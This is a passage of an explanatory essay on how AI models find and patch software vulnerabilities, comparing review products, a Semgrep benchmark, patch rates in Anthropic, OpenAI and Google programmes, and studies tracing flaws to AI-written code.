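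Supporters also go too far in treating individual vulnerabilities as irrelevant to safe coding. SVEN, SafeCoder and SecCoderX were all trained on records of real flaws and their fixes. But such training doesn't need the newest records. A five-year-old fix shows a missing path check as clearly as last week's fix does, and it is less useful to an attacker because more of the affected systems will have been updated.

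## Review, repair and the flaws that reach users

A model's skill at attacking software can make programs safer even if it doesn't change how the model writes code. After a model has written a program, a second pass can search it for flaws, confirm that an attacker could trigger them, and propose repairs. AI developers now sell this kind of review and have used it on browsers, operating systems and open-source projects. Their models have found thousands of flaws, but in the open-source programmes that publish the numbers of flaws found and patched, maintainers have patched at most about one in six.

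### From a scan to a patch

Anthropic's review product, Claude Security, comes as a hosted service for companies and as a plugin for Claude Code. Anthropic describes how the plugin works:

1. The user chooses the whole code base or part of it, and AI agents map how its parts fit together.
2. Other agents search the code for vulnerabilities.
3. Separate verifier agents examine each finding. The final report gives a severity, a confidence level and an attack scenario for each one.
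4. The user picks findings to fix, and an agent drafts each patch in a separate copy of the code.
5. Another agent reviews the patch. It has to vouch that the patch fixes the finding, adds no new vulnerability and leaves other behaviour unchanged. If it can't, the user gets a note explaining why instead of a patch.
6. The user reads the patch and decides whether to apply it.

On the download server, the search should find that a file name can lead outside the shared folder. It may miss this if the user scans only another part of the code, and two scans of the same code can produce different findings. Anthropic also warns that a wrong statement in the user's notes can hide a vulnerability. For example, if a note wrongly states that all file names come from a fixed list, the missing check looks harmless.

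False alarms often occur because the code doesn't include relevant facts. For example, the scanner may report that anyone can reach the download page when the company has put it behind a login. In the hosted service, users can correct the threat model or dismiss the finding. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Security*, dismissed findings don't reappear in later scans, so a mistaken dismissal can hide a real flaw permanently.

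A faulty patch can pass the fifth step because the reviewing agent runs the project's own tests, which typically request only ordinary files. A patch that checks the path before resolving it would pass them all. The agent also reads the patch, but it may miss the same flaws as the agent that wrote it, as Ghanem suggested.

OpenAI's counterpart, Codex Security, also builds a threat model, searches for flaws, validates them and proposes patches. It can test a finding against the running program and build a working demonstration of the flaw if the customer supplies a suitable test environment. The model's skill at attacking software helps most at this step, because a successful demonstration is better evidence than a second reading of the code.

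In the last 30 days of a private trial that began in 2025, Codex Security scanned more than 1.2 million commits, the changes that programmers save to a project. OpenAI reported 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings, or about one for every 106 commits. It said the rate of false alarms had fallen by more than half over the whole trial, but didn't publish the rate before or after.

### One hundred flaws

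Suppose a program contains 100 flaws, a reviewer finds 40% of them, and 70% of the repairs succeed. These numbers are assumed, not measured. If r is the share found and p the share of repairs that succeed, the number left is:

100 × (1 − r × p) = 100 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.7) = 72

The reviewer missed 60 of these and found the other 12, but the repairs failed. Those 12 could be especially dangerous if the team believes it has fixed them. Perfect repairs would still leave the 60 missed flaws. If the reviewer instead found 60% of all flaws and repairs still succeeded 70% of the time, 58 would remain.

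A second scan would help a lot if it missed flaws independently of the first. In that case, the two scans together would find 64 flaws, and about 55 would remain after repairs. But two scans by the same model probably miss many of the same flaws, so the real gain would be smaller.

The calculation also leaves out false alarms and the new flaws that patches introduce. If 80% of the reports are correct, the 40 real flaws come with 10 false reports that someone has to investigate. If 5% of the 40 patches each introduce a new flaw, the program ends up with 74 flaws.

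### Models compared on one access-control flaw

Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, compared how well models find one kind of access-control flaw, the insecure direct object reference (IDOR). An IDOR might let a customer see someone else's order by changing the order number in a web address. The Lunary flaw in *BountyBench* was similar. These flaws don't make the program crash, so the reviewer has to work out who should have access to what.

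Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) used 275 possible flaws in four code bases. People had checked each one and judged 144 to be real. In the table, precision is the share of a model's reports that were correct, and recall is the share of real flaws the model found.

| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.5% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.8% | 34.5% |
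| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.0% | 23.5% |
| GLM 5.2 | 82.6% | 16.0% |
| Claude Mythos, in Claude Security | 80.0% | 13.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.9% | 6.7% |

If 70% of repairs succeeded, about 73 of every 100 flaws would remain after review and repair with Opus 5, and 90 would remain with Mythos. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the most reliable reports but missed 14 of every 15 flaws, so precision alone is a poor measure of how safe the code is after a review.

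The low recall is surprising because Mythos models are among the strongest at hacking, but it may not reflect the model's ability. Semgrep could run Mythos only inside Claude Security, which searches for many kinds of flaw. Semgrep also used a language model to match Mythos's reports to the known flaws, but used fixed rules for the other models' reports.

The recall figures also seem to use different totals. Semgrep puts GLM 5.2's cost at $4.29 per run and $0.23 per real flaw, which means it found 19 flaws, one fewer than Mythos. Its recall of 16.0% implies a total of about 119 real flaws, not 144. Out of 144, its recall would be 13.2%, slightly below Mythos's, but Semgrep concludes that it beat Mythos on both measures. The scores for GPT-5.6 Luna and Opus 4.7 also fit a total of 119, with 41 and 28 flaws found, and both models found more than Mythos whichever total is used.

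The harness mattered more than the model. GPT-5.6 Sol's recall varied by a factor of 6.5 across three harnesses, and the highest recall in any harness was 72.2%. Semgrep sells its own harness, so this conclusion suits its business, but the company acknowledges that interest and kept its product out of the main tables. Endor Labs' results for Claude Fable 5 also showed a large harness effect, which makes the finding more credible.

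### What developers have found and fixed

In February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 high-severity flaws in open-source software. They focused on memory corruption because a crash or a checking tool can confirm it. In Ghostscript, a program that processes PDF files, random testing and a first reading of the code revealed no flaws. Claude then read the project's history, found an earlier security fix, and looked for other places that used the same function without the fix. It found one and built a file that crashed the program.

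Anthropic's researchers confirmed each flaw in the first round and wrote the patches by hand. They said the first patches were landing but didn't say how many flaws had been patched by then.

Firefox shows how quickly a well-staffed project can respond. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to nearly a fifth of the high-severity vulnerabilities it fixed in all of 2025. Mozilla then fixed another 271 vulnerabilities that it found while testing Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic puts that at more than 20 times Mozilla's monthly average.

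Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that after a month, the roughly 50 partners with access to Mythos Preview had together found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high- or critical-severity. Anthropic didn't say how many of the partners' flaws had been patched.

The record is clearer for the open-source projects that Anthropic scanned itself. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) lists 1,596 flaws that the company had reported by 22 May, of which 97 had patches. By 2 November, the company had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects, and 629 of those flaws had patches (Anthropic, 2026).

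| Programme | Flaws found or reported | Patched | Share patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, open source, February 2026 | More than 500 found | Not published | Unknown |
| Anthropic, open source, May 2026 | 1,596 reported | 97 | 6% |
| Anthropic, open source, November 2026 | 5,087 reported | 629 | 12% |
| OpenAI, Patch the Planet | 858 found | 143 patches accepted | 17% |
| OpenAI, Codex Security, June 2026 | Not published | More than 70,000 marked fixed by people | Unknown |
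| Google, Chrome 149 and 150 | Not published | 1,072 | Unknown |

Patch the Planet, OpenAI's programme for open-source software, pairs the company's models with human experts, including staff from the security firm Trail of Bits. OpenAI lists 263 patches for the 858 issues, and the projects' maintainers have accepted 143 of those patches. That covers 17% of the issues if each accepted patch fixes one issue. The true share may be lower, because Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes early contributions that included new tests and features as well as repairs.

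OpenAI also reported more than 500,000 Codex Security findings that its system had automatically judged to be fixed. Without the total number of findings, neither count shows what share remains open.

Google used AI to find flaws in Chrome and propose repairs. According to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), releases 149 and 150 fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 releases combined. One flaw that Google's agent found in early 2026 had been in the code for more than 13 years.

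Google DeepMind's CodeMender also writes patches for other people's software. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that it had contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects by October 2025. Since July 2026, Google has connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, its free testing service, so maintainers of C and C++ projects can receive a proposed patch with a crash report.

### Doubts about Anthropic's figures

Bruce Schneier, a security researcher, objected that almost none of the flaws in the May update had patches and that Anthropic was withholding the details. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he also rejected the idea that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities.

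Anthropic explained that it usually gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes a flaw, and most of that time remained. It also thought it had missed some unannounced patches, but acknowledged that its reports were adding to an overloaded system. The 90-day period was a reasonable explanation in May. It explains less of the 12% figure in November, although some of those reports were also recent.

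In September, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, compared Anthropic's public records. He found 202 fixed flaws in the detailed ledger, while Anthropic claimed 421 on its dashboard (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Eighteen published findings already had a patch when Anthropic reported them.

Garrity also compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. Outside firms and Anthropic had found a similar gap in May, when they checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical and agreed with that rating for 62.4%. A team that repairs flaws strictly in Claude's order would therefore spend some of its time on less urgent ones.

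Outside firms judged 94.2% of the Anthropic findings they reviewed by November to be real. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), that figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix, which maintainers still have to deal with. Of the five findings reported for the download tool curl, one was a vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms, though five reports are too few to estimate a general rate.

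### The cost of human review

Finding a possible flaw now takes much less human work than confirming and fixing it. By November, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, and outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. Anthropic says human review limits how fast it can disclose flaws. It sent another 3,225 findings to maintainers without the same independent review, sometimes at the maintainers' request.

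That leaves roughly 28,000 candidates that have gone through neither route. Before Google automated much of the work, checking a Chrome security report took 5 to 30 minutes, and sometimes longer. At 30 minutes each, 28,000 candidates would take 14,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work for one person. The work would probably take longer than that, because Anthropic's reviewers have to reproduce flaws in hundreds of unfamiliar projects and write detailed reports.

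Patching is even slower. The number of patched flaws in Anthropic's programme rose by 532 between 22 May and 2 November, about three a day. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch the remaining 4,458 flaws that Anthropic had reported. Some of these may never need a patch, but Anthropic also has confirmed flaws that it hasn't yet reported.

Many maintainers have little time for this work. OpenAI cites research on widely used open-source projects, which found that fewer than ten developers wrote over 90% of a year's new code in 94% of them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. Ready-made patches can help only if they are good. Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, write that many maintainers have received AI-generated patches that weren't worth the effort of checking. Google's engineers therefore review each CodeMender patch for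 OSS-Fuzz before sending it, at least during the trial phase.

Companies can fix their own code faster because they can assign staff to the work instead of waiting for a volunteer. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, customers used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities.

A patch protects users only once they install it. Chrome's source code is public, so attackers can study a fix before most browsers have received it. Fixes typically used to take weeks to reach most browsers. Google is testing a schedule of two security releases a week and ways to apply updates without restarting the browser. It says triage, repair, testing and release take one or two days, and that waiting for users to restart can add significantly to the risk.

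### Tracing known vulnerabilities to AI tools

Most of these programmes review software regardless of who wrote it, and much of that software is older than AI coding tools. To count the flaws that reach users through AI-written code, researchers have to identify which code an AI wrote.

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* checks whether publicly reported vulnerabilities came from AI-written code. It starts with the commit that fixed a flaw and uses the project's history to find the commit that introduced it. It then looks for signs of an AI tool, such as a bot's email address or a line naming the tool as co-author. Finally, it uses a language model to check whether that commit caused the vulnerability.

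From May 2025 to 24 March 2026, the register listed 78 vulnerabilities linked to AI tools, 43 of them high or critical in severity. One of them, in the AI agent program OpenClaw, is the same kind of flaw as the one in the download function. OpenClaw put an external identifier straight into a file path, so a file could end up outside the intended folder.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, the monthly count rose from 6 in January to 15 in February and at least 35 in March. But the register has no comparison group of human-written code, and it can't show how many AI-written changes were safe.

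It also misses many cases. It could trace a fix for only 24% of the 46,831 advisories it scanned, and some developers also remove the marks that AI tools leave. Hanqing Zhao of the Georgia Tech team gives OpenClaw as an example in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*. The project had more than 300 security advisories and appeared largely AI-written, but the team could confirm AI involvement in only about 20. Zhao therefore calls the total a lower bound and warns against using it to calculate AI's share of all vulnerabilities.

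Estimates of how much code AI agents write depend on the detection method. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched a collection of more than 180 million code repositories. They found 28,154 commits when they looked only for Claude Code's bot account. When they also searched for its signature in commit messages, the total rose to 850,157, about 30 times as many. Cursor left no trace in the commits of an earlier snapshot, although its configuration file appeared in 28,909 projects.

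These differences make the number of vulnerabilities in a register an unreliable way to rank AI tools. Claude Code often signs its commits, so researchers can trace its mistakes more easily. A tool that leaves no signature may have caused just as many vulnerabilities.

### Following AI-written changes

Studies of commits can count flaws that nobody has reported. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) examined about 302,600 AI-authored commits in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. They identified the author from explicit signs such as account names and co-author lines. They ran static analysis on the code before and after each commit and counted an issue as new only if it appeared on a line the commit had changed.

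This produced 484,366 issues. Of these, 89.3% were code smells, which make software harder to maintain but aren't necessarily errors. The other 10.7%, or about 52,000, were security issues and functional errors. Depending on the AI tool, 7.5% to 14.8% of commits introduced at least one issue of any kind.

At the time of the study, 22.7% of the tracked issues were still in the latest version of the code. The rest were not always repaired deliberately, since a later rewrite can also remove an issue. The 22.7% covers all kinds of issues, so it isn't an estimate of how many security flaws survive. The method compares each project before and after an AI commit, so it doesn't show whether people would have introduced fewer issues making the same changes.

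In a smaller study, Schreiber and Tippe examined 7,703 files that they attributed to AI tools, all from public GitHub projects. According to the summary in *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026), Python did worst, with at least one recognisable weakness in 12.1% of files. This is much lower than the failure rates in the benchmarks, which focus on tasks where a flaw is likely.

*The Quiet Contributions* (2026) examined "silent" pull requests from AI agents, which are requests for a project to accept a change that receive no comments or discussion. Of these, 98.53% left the number of detected vulnerabilities unchanged. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a request that removes one flaw and adds another also counts as no change, and many requests may not have touched security-sensitive code.

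The study compared accepted requests with rejected ones and did not test whether AI-written requests differed from human ones. In this sample, a request's effect on vulnerabilities made no difference to whether the project accepted it, so the decision to accept or reject a change did not filter for security.

None of these methods can separate the effect of the AI tool from the choices of the people who use it. Developers may give AI agents easier tasks, or use them more in new projects with few security checks. A controlled study avoids this problem by randomly assigning developers to work with or without a tool, then testing the finished code. Such studies are usually small and use short tasks, so researchers need both kinds of evidence.

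### Why rising totals can hide safer code

More vulnerabilities in AI-written code need not mean that each piece of code is worse. The number that a register links to AI depends on at least four things:

C = V × r × d × a

The number of reported flaws traced to AI tools is V × r × d × a, where V is the amount of AI-written code, r is the number of flaws per unit of code, d is the share of those flaws that someone finds and reports, and a is the share of reported flaws that researchers can trace to an AI tool. If V doubles, r falls by a quarter, d doubles and a rises by half, the number grows by a factor of 2 × 0.75 × 2 × 1.5 = 4.5, even though the code has become safer.

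These numbers are invented, but large changes in volume do happen. Khosravani and Mockus found that commits traceable to AI agents rose from 75,000 in December 2024 to about 320,000 a month by mid-2025. If better models had halved the number of flaws per commit over the same period, the total number of new flaws would still have more than doubled, and users would have faced more flaws.

Vulnerability discovery is also changing quickly. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reports a mid-year forecast of about 66,000 CVE records for 2026, more than 46% above the original forecast. The forecasters attribute the increase to AI-assisted discovery and changes in reporting. Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* found that the monthly number of records began rising faster in October 2022, before AI tools could plausibly explain it, so an older trend also contributes.

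A better measure would be flaws per AI-written change, with researchers searching equally hard each year and examining human-written changes the same way. They would also need to account for the kind of task, since working on a login page carries more risk than changing the colour of a button.

None of these sources shows that a developer's offensive work has led to fewer flaws in deployed AI-written code. The closest evidence comes from Google, whose AI tools scan changes to Chrome every day and in May 2026 stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities before release. This shows that skill at finding flaws can protect users from flaws in new code. But the scans cover all changes, and Google doesn't say how many of these vulnerabilities came from AI-written code or how many others got through.

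A company could test the link directly by randomly assigning AI-written changes to either its usual checks or those checks plus a review by a model that is very good at finding flaws. It would then search all the released code equally hard for vulnerabilities. Repeating the test with a weaker model as reviewer would show how much the stronger model's extra attack skill contributes.
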